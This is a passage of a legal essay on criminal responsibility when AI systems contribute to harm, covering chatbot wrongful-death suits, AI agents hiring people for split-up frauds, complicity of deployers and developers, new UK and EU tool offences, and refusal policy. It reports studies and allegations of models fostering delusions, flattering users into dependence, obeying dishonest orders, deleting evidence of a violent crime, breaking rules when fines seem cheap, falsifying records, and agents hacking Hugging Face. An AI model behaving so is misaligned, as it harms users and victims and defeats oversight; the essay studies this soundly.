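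Some families cite criminal law in their civil claims. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* identifies four suits that rely on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, one of which also alleges manslaughter. The families' lawyers argue that OpenAI was negligent because it violated these statutes. This may be harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, because the suicide offense requires a deliberate act, which raises the question of who acted deliberately.

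Other cases involve delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, lawyers allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". If the allegations are true, his case looks much like the Cat King case, except that nobody played the part of the woman who invented the story. Soelberg would be the only possible principal offender, unless he was insane, in which case there would be none.

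In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case brought by his estate while related proceedings continued in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned the overlap between the federal and state cases. It did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

Raine's case and the state case over Adams's death are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which a judge ordered in January 2026. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 suits as of 1 December.

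One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The father alleges persuasion more than false information, and a court might have trouble separating the product's design from the philosophy in its responses.

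Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of falsely presenting its products as safe, particularly to parents. The states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They further allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of emotion to make users dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

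The attorneys general have partly avoided the problem of finding a person with the required mental state. They allege that OpenAI's own statements deceived the public. People at the company wrote and approved those statements, so a court can ask what they knew. But proving that OpenAI misled parents about safety would not prove that anyone there meant to drive a child to suicide.

A company may also learn that a particular user poses a risk. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If an employee restored such an account knowing that its owner would use it to plan an attack, whether the employee was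 an accessory would still depend on what he intended.

### How much a model can change someone's mind

Most of these suits depend on how one conversation, or months of them, affected one person. Experiments can show whether the alleged influence is plausible, but not whether it occurred in a particular case.

Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, gave 1,242 Americans an online quiz that paid money for correct answers. Some participants chatted with a persuader, either a person paid to succeed or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People without a persuader answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 62% when a human argued for wrong answers and to about 55% when the model did. The model was also better than the human persuaders at steering people towards correct answers.

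*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of political opinions, with almost 77,000 British participants and 19 models. The most persuasive combination of training and prompting moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. It did so mainly by making many factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate.

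These are large effects for short conversations, and both studies used models that are now old. But answering a quiz question wrongly is very different from killing somebody. The participants also had no reason to fear prison, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade them. A companion chatbot may have no such instruction, but it may talk for months with a user who trusts it.

The studies better support the claim that models can deceive people than the claim that models can take away their freedom to choose. But a person who commits a crime because of a lie about the reasons for it does not normally become the deceiver's instrument. A man who burns down his rival's shop because a model invented statistics about the rival still knows that he is burning it down.

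### People hired by AI agents

A model that can pay people may not need to be very persuasive. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform on which AI agents can hire people, whom he calls "taskers", for physical jobs such as taking photographs or attending meetings. One agent advertised for somebody to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into jobs that each look harmless.

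To defraud pensioners, an AI agent could hire one person to register a company, another to record a friendly telephone greeting and a student to collect envelopes from elderly people's homes. The envelopes contain bank cards. Registering companies and collecting envelopes are ordinary jobs, and none of the three needs to know about the others.

If the student honestly believes that he is working for the bank, he is not guilty, even though he tells each pensioner something untrue. Krook treats him as an innocent agent and says that responsibility passes to whoever coordinated the crime. This identifies an offender if a fraudster told the model to set up the scheme, since the fraudster committed the fraud through the student. If a user asked only for a lawful way to make money and suspected nothing, there is no offender, as in the pyramid scheme.

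The student may instead wonder why a bank pays in cryptocurrency and wants the envelopes left in a station locker, but decide not to ask. Krook says this "don't ask questions" approach might amount to wilful ignorance, which could satisfy the mental element. In England, prosecutors may not need to prove wilful ignorance, because a student who says "I'm from your bank" while doubting it already makes a false statement under the Fraud Act. They would still have to prove that he was dishonest and meant to make a gain or cause a loss, and a jury might not believe that someone earning £12 an hour meant to cheat anybody.

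If he understands the scheme and carries on, he is a principal offender, whoever or whatever offered him the job.

A person who knowingly helps from a distance is harder to classify. Suppose no human ordered the fraud, but a woman lets the agent use her bank account, knowing that the money comes from deceived pensioners. Krook would treat her as an accessory, since an accessory can be guilty even if the principal is not. But in the English cases behind that rule, a human had performed the conduct of the offence, whereas here a model made the calls. Prosecutors might do better to argue that she joined in the fraud as a principal offender by using the model's false statements to obtain the money. That argument is stronger if she could direct the agent or was to keep a share than if she only received a fixed fee.

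Krook also suggests that taskers may come to owe a duty of reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, such as checking before they accept a large transfer of money. Such a duty could help victims recover their losses. It would be a poor basis for a fraud conviction, because fraud requires dishonesty and a courier may only have been careless. The people who take these jobs may also know less about AI than anyone else involved.

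Taskers may also be the only people the police can find. Krook points out that if a user hides his identity, there will be a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. The tasker's messages could then be the best evidence of what the user wanted. Krook imagines an agent writing that its human had asked for one thing but it had decided to request another. Such a message might help clear the user, though a careful fraudster could tell his model to send it.

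## When a deployer builds a system for harmful use

The deployer of the fraud service knows that his customers rent it to cheat pensioners, so he is plainly guilty of some offence. He may be a principal offender for what the service itself does and an accessory to what his customers do with it.

### Two roles in one business

Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139 involves both deployers and users. In February 2025 the company alleged that the network had used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, altered the services, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users, who made the images.

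The suit is civil, but criminal law would classify these people in much the same way. If the allegations are true, anyone who logged in with stolen details is a principal offender for the unauthorised access. Where making the images is a crime, the user who makes them is the principal offender, and the provider who sold him access and instructions is an accessory.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot that had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped people run romance scams, in which a fraudster courts someone online and then asks for money. If the bot drafts a message and a customer sends it, the customer commits the fraud. The bot's maker is an accessory if he meant to help, even if he never learned a victim's name. If no customer had committed or attempted a fraud, prosecutors would need a separate charge against the maker, such as assisting or encouraging crime.

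The deployer of the fraud service is more directly involved in the crime because his own system makes the calls, using a story that he wrote. An English court could find that he and the customer both made the false statement, which would make them joint principals. It would not matter that the customer kept the pensioners' savings, because the Fraud Act covers an intention to make a gain for somebody else. If the deployer only sold software that customers ran on their own computers, "accessory" would describe him better.

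Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people raise a similar question. According to the solicitor Helen Holder, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 targets both those who create such images and those who request them. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that a person commits the requesting offence by intentionally requesting a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that the adult consents. A man who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks the app to undress her therefore commits an offence by asking, and if the app is his tool, he also creates the image.

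It is less clear whether the app's operator also creates the image, since he has never heard of the colleague. But he let his customers choose the victim, as the doctor in Hefendehl's example might have let the nurse choose the patient. A court could find that he intended to create an image of anyone whose photograph a customer uploaded.

### A crime divided into harmless steps

A deployer can build a system for fraud without asking any model to commit it. He could have one model sort a list of names by age, ask another for a friendly telephone greeting and use a third to turn text into speech, then combine the results with his own program. An ordinary business such as a bakery might make each of these requests, so no single request shows the system's purpose.

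Dividing the work does little to reduce the deployer's guilt. The criminal conduct is making the false statement to the pensioner, and he arranged for his system to make it, knowing it was false.

Dividing the work makes it harder to discover what the deployer is doing. Mukherjee and Chang argue that systems with many agents turn a gap in responsibility into an "accountability chasm", because nobody can trace the harm back through them. In their example, CreatorBot divided the work itself, so the user's innocent request was the only human instruction. When a person designs the division, his program amounts to a written plan of the crime and gives a prosecutor who obtains it excellent evidence of purpose. If the prosecutor has only a developer's logs, they may show only that a model sorted a list.

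Dividing a task among AI agents is not suspicious in itself, since honest businesses also use tools that do this. Mukherjee and Chang point out that by 2026 commercial tools could routinely turn one instruction into work for a team of agents.

The companies that supply the individual steps are usually innocent because they do not know about the other steps. The American doctrine of collective knowledge lets a prosecutor combine what different employees of a company know, but not what different companies know, so it does not help if the deployer spreads the steps over three companies. If the deployer buys every step from one developer, they all pass through that developer's servers, but the doctrine helps only if employees have read them.

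The deployer's own staff may know more. A programmer who works only on the speech component may have noticed that every test call begins with the name of a bank. If he thinks the product is very likely meant for fraud and avoids asking, he may be wilfully blind.

### Whether the deployer commands an organisation

A deployer who builds a system for harmful use resembles an official who commits crimes from his desk by commanding an organisation of replaceable people. Models seem easier to replace than soldiers, because if one refuses, the program can send the request to another. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some refused to take part and others carried on.

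But the German doctrine matters mainly when the person who carries out the order is also guilty. A model is not guilty, so the deployer is a direct perpetrator even without the doctrine.

A soldier who refuses an order can be replaced by another who may obey, but copies of the same model have the same training and will tend to refuse the same requests. A deployer whose request is refused may have to switch to a different model or disguise his purpose, and disguising it is closer to deceiving a nurse than to commanding a soldier.

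The comparison fits his customers even less well. They choose the victims, pay him for the service and can stop whenever they like, so he is not giving them orders. The comparison might fit human couriers who work for him, know what they are collecting and are easy to replace. The BGH has already applied the doctrine to businesses. Roxin's objection that employees of a law-abiding company can be expected to refuse unlawful orders hardly applies when the whole business is a fraud.

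### Backpage and FedEx

Many services have some criminal customers but don't exist to serve them. Just Security compares two American prosecutions to show how the law distinguishes these services from those that do.

Backpage was a classified ads website that the Justice Department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. The authorities seized it in 2018. Prosecutors said its staff deleted explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, and coached advertisers on wording that would pass the site's own checks. The company also limited how many reports of child exploitation it sent to the national centre that collects them. When its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win that business.

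Two executives pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three others and acquitted two operations managers. It found one of the three, the co-founder Michael Lacey, guilty only of money laundering. The main charges were under the Travel Act, which makes it a crime in itself to promote or facilitate certain unlawful businesses. Anyone who breaks that law is therefore a principal offender, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to promote the unlawful business.

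The case against FedEx over illegal online pharmacies, by contrast, failed after four days. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. FedEx's competitor UPS had taken similar allegations seriously enough to pay $40 million to settle them.

Just Security draws three factors from the comparison:

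- **How specific the help was.** Backpage's staff edited individual advertisements, while FedEx delivered parcels.
- **Whether criminals received special treatment.** Advice on disguising an offer of prostitution is useful only to people who are selling it. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else.
- **Whether the company shaped its business around crime.** Backpage adapted its product to profit from prostitution advertisements. The pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

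The fraud service fails on all three. A general chatbot does well on the second and third, but the first is a poor guide to its developer's intent. A model's help is often very specific, since it can correct the exact letter a fraudster is about to send. At Backpage, specific help was good evidence of intent because a person had read the advertisement and chosen what to change. If no employee has read the fraudster's letter, the model's edits don't show what anyone at the company wanted. A court should therefore look for specific choices by people, such as an engineer's decision to add a feature fraudsters had requested.

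Two cases are also a narrow basis for a general test, especially since the Justice Department never explained why it dropped one of them. The result might differ in other jurisdictions. In England, for example, if a FedEx manager had known that a particular pharmacy was illegal and kept delivering for it, a jury could have inferred that he intended to help.

### Three Supreme Court rulings

Since 2023 the US Supreme Court has ruled for companies in three civil cases about other people's misuse of their products.

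In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that Islamic State supporters had used social media to recruit and raise money, and that the social media companies knew this and did too little to remove them. The court held that the companies had at most "stood back and watched", which was not enough to make them liable.

The case most relevant to criminal law is the US Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico's government said that up to 90% of the guns recovered at crime scenes there came from the United States, and it sued seven American gun manufacturers. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Mexico tried to use an exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers, so the justices had to apply the criminal law of complicity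 in a civil case.

Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, held that Mexico's allegations were not enough. Mexico said that the manufacturers knew which dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico had named no rogue dealer. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had failed to control how dealers sold their guns, for example by banning bulk sales. The court treated that as a failure to act, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice without a separate duty to act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reports that the court did not think a company becomes the accomplice of independent shops merely because it has not made them obey the law.

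Mexico's last argument was about design and marketing. Colt sold a pistol called "El Jefe" and another with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, which Mexico said appealed to the cartels. Kagan replied that the pistols might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. A developer could make the same argument about a model with few safeguards, which may attract novelists and security researchers as well as criminals.

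The opinion contrasts these companies with the pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, a 1943 criminal case, which did much more than sell a lawful product to a customer who misused it. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month by post. A typical doctor bought about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this one was getting at least 300 times the usual amount of morphine. The pharmacy offered him discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and kept selling to him despite warnings from the authorities.

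The third case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, concerned music piracy. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox, an internet provider, received more than 160,000 notices about infringement by its subscribers. It responded with warnings and suspensions, but Sony said Cox should have disconnected more subscribers. A jury awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion.

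The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended the infringement. The copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) observes that the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which a company was liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

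Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes her concurrence as based on the ordinary law of aiding and abetting and suggests that the ruling could affect generative AI services.

*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not bind a criminal court, but its idea of a tailored service is close to Just Security's third factor. The three rulings make it hard to argue that an AI company becomes an accomplice under federal law merely because it knows that some customers are criminals. They are much less relevant to a company that knows what one particular customer is doing.

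### The Justice Department on neutral tools

In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, similarly told a cryptocurrency industry audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". As Just Security reports, he added that developers of neutral tools should generally not be responsible when other people misuse them. He was talking about digital assets, but described the law as technology-neutral.

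The speech does not bind a court or a future administration, or stop a state such as Florida from prosecuting. Earlier that month, a federal jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency tool Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. A developer who does not want to help criminals may still break a rule about how he runs his own business.

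### Deployers, developers and open weights

Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let deployers use it over the internet. Others publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The table shows how the American and English rules apply to each party when a customer uses the system for fraud.

| Party | Likely position | What would strengthen the case against him |
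|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a service built for fraud | Accessory, and possibly a joint principal | His own system makes the calls, or he takes a share of the money |
| Deployer of a general service | Normally not guilty | He teaches fraudsters to avoid detection or builds features for them |
| Developer selling access | Normally not guilty | Its staff know what one deployer is doing and adapt the model to suit him |
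| Publisher of open weights | Normally not guilty | He trains the model for fraud or advertises it to fraudsters |

A developer that sells access is more exposed than a gun manufacturer. It may deal directly with the deployer, can close his account and may be able to read what he sends. Suppose an employee discovers that one account belongs to the fraud service, and a manager keeps it open for the fees. Prosecutors could then name the customer and the manager, whereas Mexico could not identify a single rogue dealer.

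That might still not be enough under American federal law. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that supplying a known rogue dealer could ever amount to aiding and abetting without something more. *Direct Sales* suggests that a discount for a customer whose only business is impersonating banks, for example, might count as something more. In England, continuing to supply the model after learning of the fraud could be enough if the jury inferred an intention to help. A German court could convict too, because the deployer's only aim is a crime.

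If the manager is senior enough, the developer itself could be guilty in England. The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026, and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* explains that it extends the rule about senior managers from economic crimes to all offences.

The publisher of open weights has less control and usually less knowledge. He cannot withdraw every copy or see what people do with them, and he may have published the model years before a particular fraud. He benefits from *Smith & Wesson*, under which an ordinary seller is not guilty merely for knowing that some buyers will misuse a product. But he would lose much of that protection if he trained the model on scripts for defrauding pensioners and advertised it on a criminals' forum. Publishing it for free would not help him, since an accessory can be guilty without profiting.

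A company that reads its customers' requests has a better chance of stopping a crime, but it is also more likely to acquire the knowledge that makes it an accessory. Whether the law should require companies to read those requests is a separate question from whether they are guilty under current law.

### Making the tool a crime

Parliament can avoid much of this argument by making it an offence to supply the tool. The supplier is then the principal offender of that offence, and prosecutors do not have to prove that a customer also committed a crime.

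Under section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, it is already an offence in English law to make, supply or offer to supply an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. A deployer who builds a fraud service is therefore guilty as soon as he offers it for rent, even if nobody subscribes. The developer of the general model that the service runs on is not guilty unless it intends the model to be used for fraud.

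The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a similar offence for image generators used to make child sexual abuse material. Section 72 covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" for creating such images, including a program or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. A person accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Someone accused of making the generator cannot use this defence, presumably because he is expected to know what he made it for.

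This offence was not yet in force in August 2026, when the government's legislation website published a later copy of the Act's part on *Sexual offences and offenders*. Until it comes into force, prosecutors have to rely on other offences, such as making the images or helping someone else to make them.

The wording "for use" should protect the developer of an ordinary image model that a user misuses, but it clearly covers a person who retrains such a model specifically to produce abuse images. It also creates a problem for people who test whether models can produce such images, and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate defence for testing.

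Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further by banning the making or supply of tools for creating fake intimate images. It has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) presents the offence as a ban on nudification tools. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for creating such images. A developer who says he built an "art app" may therefore be guilty if everything about the app suggests otherwise.

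The defendant can avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make such images without consent. This standard is much closer to a test of carelessness than the law of accessories is. It makes sense for an app whose main feature is undressing people, but it may be harsh on a small company that supplies a general image editor and overlooks one safeguard. The company's lawyers would first argue that no reasonable person would think the editor was for making intimate images.

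That first argument matters for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After users had it produce sexualised pictures of real people, the regulators Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X, the social network that offered it. According to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*, Ofcom could not investigate xAI itself. Grok also answers questions and writes code, so it is hard to argue that xAI supplied the whole chatbot for the purpose of making intimate images. A prosecutor might do better to focus on the image-editing feature, particularly if xAI kept offering it after learning how people were using it. But this offence could not apply to anything xAI did before June 2026.

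The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The AI Act distinguishes between the "provider", who puts a system on the market, and the "deployer", who uses it. Somebody who builds and sells a nudification app would normally be a provider. He breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system can be expected to make them reliably and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A business that uses the system breaks the ban only if it uses it to make the images. The Act mainly relies on fines from regulators, so a violation will not necessarily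 lead to a criminal conviction.

For a provider who did not intend the images, the ban applies only if people can make them "without requiring significant technical modification" of the system. This condition matters most for open-weight models. A publisher may break the ban if the model produces the images on request, but probably not if somebody first has to retrain it extensively. Light retraining takes much less work, and regulators will have to decide whether it counts as significant modification.

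## What the allocation of roles implies for refusal policy

A crime that depends on another person can fail if that person refuses. The uncle who told his eleven-year-old nephew to kill the boy's mother failed because the boy told her. Roxin's desk perpetrator avoids that risk because he can replace anyone who refuses. A user who gives the job to a model may face no refusal unless the developer has trained the model to refuse.

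A refusal policy is the set of rules by which a model declines, limits or answers requests that could lead to harm. Criminal law doesn't impose such rules on the model, which cannot commit an offence, so the developer has to write them. The policy can also affect whether a crime takes place. If the model in the ordered fraud refuses to make the calls, no pensioner is lied to and the user may have only prepared a fraud, though he can still try another model.

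### Dishonest orders to people and to machines

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and machines respond to dishonest instructions. It reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

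In most of the studies, participants rolled a die ten times in private, reported each number and received one US cent per point. About 95% of people who made their own reports were honest. When people had to write exact rules for a machine to follow, such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6", about 75% were honest. When they chose example data to train the machine on, about half were honest. The last group only had to set a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and 12 to 16% of them chose full accuracy.

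Setting the dial is like giving one of the vaguer instructions a user might give in the fraud on pensioners. Someone who turns it to "maximize profit" has probably guessed what the machine will do, but has not written down a lie. The method that led to the most cheating therefore gives a prosecutor the weakest evidence of intent.

Other participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die task they asked people for it about as often as they asked machines. The human agents carried out 42% of the instructions that called for full cheating, although they earned a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting taxable income, the figures were 26% and 61%.

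The researchers then added warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting the die helped more than a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The ban worked best at the end of the user's message. That placement is awkward because somebody would have to write a new ban for every kind of task and attach it to the instructions of the person who wants to cheat. GPT-4 responded to the warnings much more readily than the three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

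Cheating researchers out of a few cents is a minor offence, and a developer might reasonably have focused on preventing worse things. The models are also old; OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Newer models and more serious orders

A more recent experiment, in Rivasseau's *I must delete the evidence* (2026), involved a much worse crime. Each of 16 models monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, agrees to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then writes to a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that the employee has been "taken care of... permanently" and asks it to delete the man's messages.

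In January 2026 Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models. The models deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs, and 12 of them did so in at least half of their runs. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large deleted messages every time, after reasoning openly about the fraud or the violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

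Claude 3.5 Sonnet had obeyed 98% of the orders to cheat fully at dice, so a model's record on petty dishonesty is a poor guide to what it will do about a serious crime. Rivasseau's result also comes from a single scenario, and some of the models may have recognised it as a test. But most of the models did what the chief executive wanted, and a human employee who deleted those messages, knowing what they were, would be in serious trouble.

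In ordinary businesses the pressure is usually subtler. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models on buying office supplies for a fictional company. A new environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Across a range of conditions, the models followed the regulation between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

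When the regulation was a plain command and the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the 12 models always obeyed it. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell to 34%. It apparently treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Requests from managers to save money also caused large compliance failures. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule it was breaking in its stated reasoning. If a purchasing clerk had written those notes, they would be good evidence that he knew he was breaking the rule.

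A model may break a rule without being ordered to if it can infer what the company wants. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on records such as tax reports and medical claims. When the prompt only implied that the organisation reported things differently from the facts, the average rate of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether 18 models would lie to customers about what a company owed them. Each model was first checked to make sure it knew the right answer, then given a reason to deny the claim. The results varied a great deal between model families, and training for honesty reduced the lying.

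Refusal has improved for some orders in some models, but a developer can't assume that it will improve by itself. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports the same tendency to put the task ahead of the law in a field that doesn't involve physical violence.

### What OpenAI tells its models to refuse

The *Model Spec* (2025) is OpenAI's published formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Its rules on crime date from October 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's summaries of later updates, up to August 2026, mention no change to them. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Anthropic has published a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution.

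Several of OpenAI's rules closely resemble distinctions in criminal law, beginning with the user's stated intent. In one example, a user asks for help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and wants to know its volume so that he can buy enough explosives. The model should refuse, but it should calculate the same volume for a user who asks about abomb of that size without saying anything about building one.

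The calculation is the same in both cases, and anyone with a school textbook can do it. OpenAI explains that helping after the user has revealed an illicit purpose would be an "implicit endorsement" of that purpose. The BGH reasons in much the same way about a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a burglar a screwdriver, even if the shop next door sells the same one.

If the user's purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions and help. This matches the treatment of neutral assistance, where a shopkeeper who merely suspects a customer of bad intentions is not usually guilty. But OpenAI adds that the model should never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. In a human, that might look like wilful blindness, like a courier preferring not to know what is in the suitcase. It makes more sense for a chatbot, because a fraudster would lie and everybody else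 would have to explain themselves.

OpenAI expects the model to notice what a person implies but doesn't say. If a user writes that he has lost his job, can't pay his rent and wants to know where to buy a rope, the model should respond to the risk of suicide rather than name a shop.

A user can also lie about his purpose. OpenAI wants the model to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but OpenAI calls that "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and deals with it through its usage policies, which let it act against the user's account. Criminal law likewise blames the liar rather than the helper he deceived.

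Under OpenAI's policy, the model should not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine or steps for making a biological weapon, whatever reason the user offers. This differs from the law of complicity, which would acquit a deceived chemist however dangerous his advice turned out to be. A developer that expects thousands of people to try the same lie has good reason to be stricter than a court.

A rule about translation reflects the difference between supplying words and performing an act. A user may ask the model to translate, summarise or correct certain restricted material that he has supplied, because he already has it and the model adds little. The permission covers only information, so the model must not carry out a forbidden action even if somebody describes it as a translation.

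OpenAI is also strict about what a model does without instructions. An agent should work within a scope that it and the user both understand, including what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Within that scope, it should avoid side effects that are hard to reverse, and it must not hack or deceive anyone unless its instructions explicitly authorise this. It should assume that its actions have real effects, even if it suspects it is in a simulation. OpenAI's agents went well outside any such scope when they broke into Hugging Face.

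When a model causes harm beyond what its user intended, which criminal law treats as a problem of excess, there may be no offender at all, as in Krook's pyramid scheme example. Fear of prison can't prevent that kind of harm, so the model's own restraint matters more than it does when a guilty user has ordered the harm.

A model can refuse the harmful part of a request and still help with whatever it safely can. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls "safe completion", in September 2025. For example, a user who wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim should get advice on appealing to the insurer.

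The model should not enforce the law either. OpenAI forbids it to enforce law or morality on its own initiative, for instance by whistleblowing, though it should try to prevent imminent harm by warning the people it is talking to. Similarly, English law generally does not punish people merely for failing to report a crime. GPT-5.2 came close to OpenAI's limit when it tried to get help for the man in Rivasseau's basement, but it is hard to wish it had kept quiet.

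### Three levels of strictness

The roles in criminal law suggest a refusal policy with three levels.

A model should be strictest about acts that it would perform itself. If it phones the pensioners and says it is their bank, it completes the fraudulent act, and a person may have no later chance to reconsider. Similarly, in the recruited courier case, a model that writes to tell a student he is working for the bank is carrying out the deception, even though the student collects the cards.

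A model should be somewhat less strict when it would only help a person whose purpose is evident. In the milder version of the fraud case, the user wants a script and will make the calls himself. Once he has explained what the script is for, there is no good reason for the model to write it, even though he may lose his nerve or lie badly. A user's purpose can also be evident when he hasn't stated it, as in many of the conversations that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested on ten chatbots.

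The model can be most permissive about neutral assistance, such as explaining how bank impersonation scams work to someone who has given no sign of wanting to run one. Many people who ask will be worried that their parents could be scammed.

These levels follow the legal roles, but a developer can use them without believing that a model can be guilty. It can defend them by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks.

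### A worked illustration

Suppose many people send a model exactly the same message. It cannot tell them apart, so it has to give them all the same answer. Let *p* be the share who mean to do harm, and *B* the benefit of a helpful answer to each of the others. Let *u* be the uplift, meaning how much the answer raises the chance that someone who means harm succeeds, and *H* the harm if they do.

The average benefit per request is (1 − *p*) × *B*, because only the people who mean no harm count towards it. The average added harm is *p* × *u* × *H*. The model should answer if

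(1 − *p*)*B* > *p* × *u* × *H*

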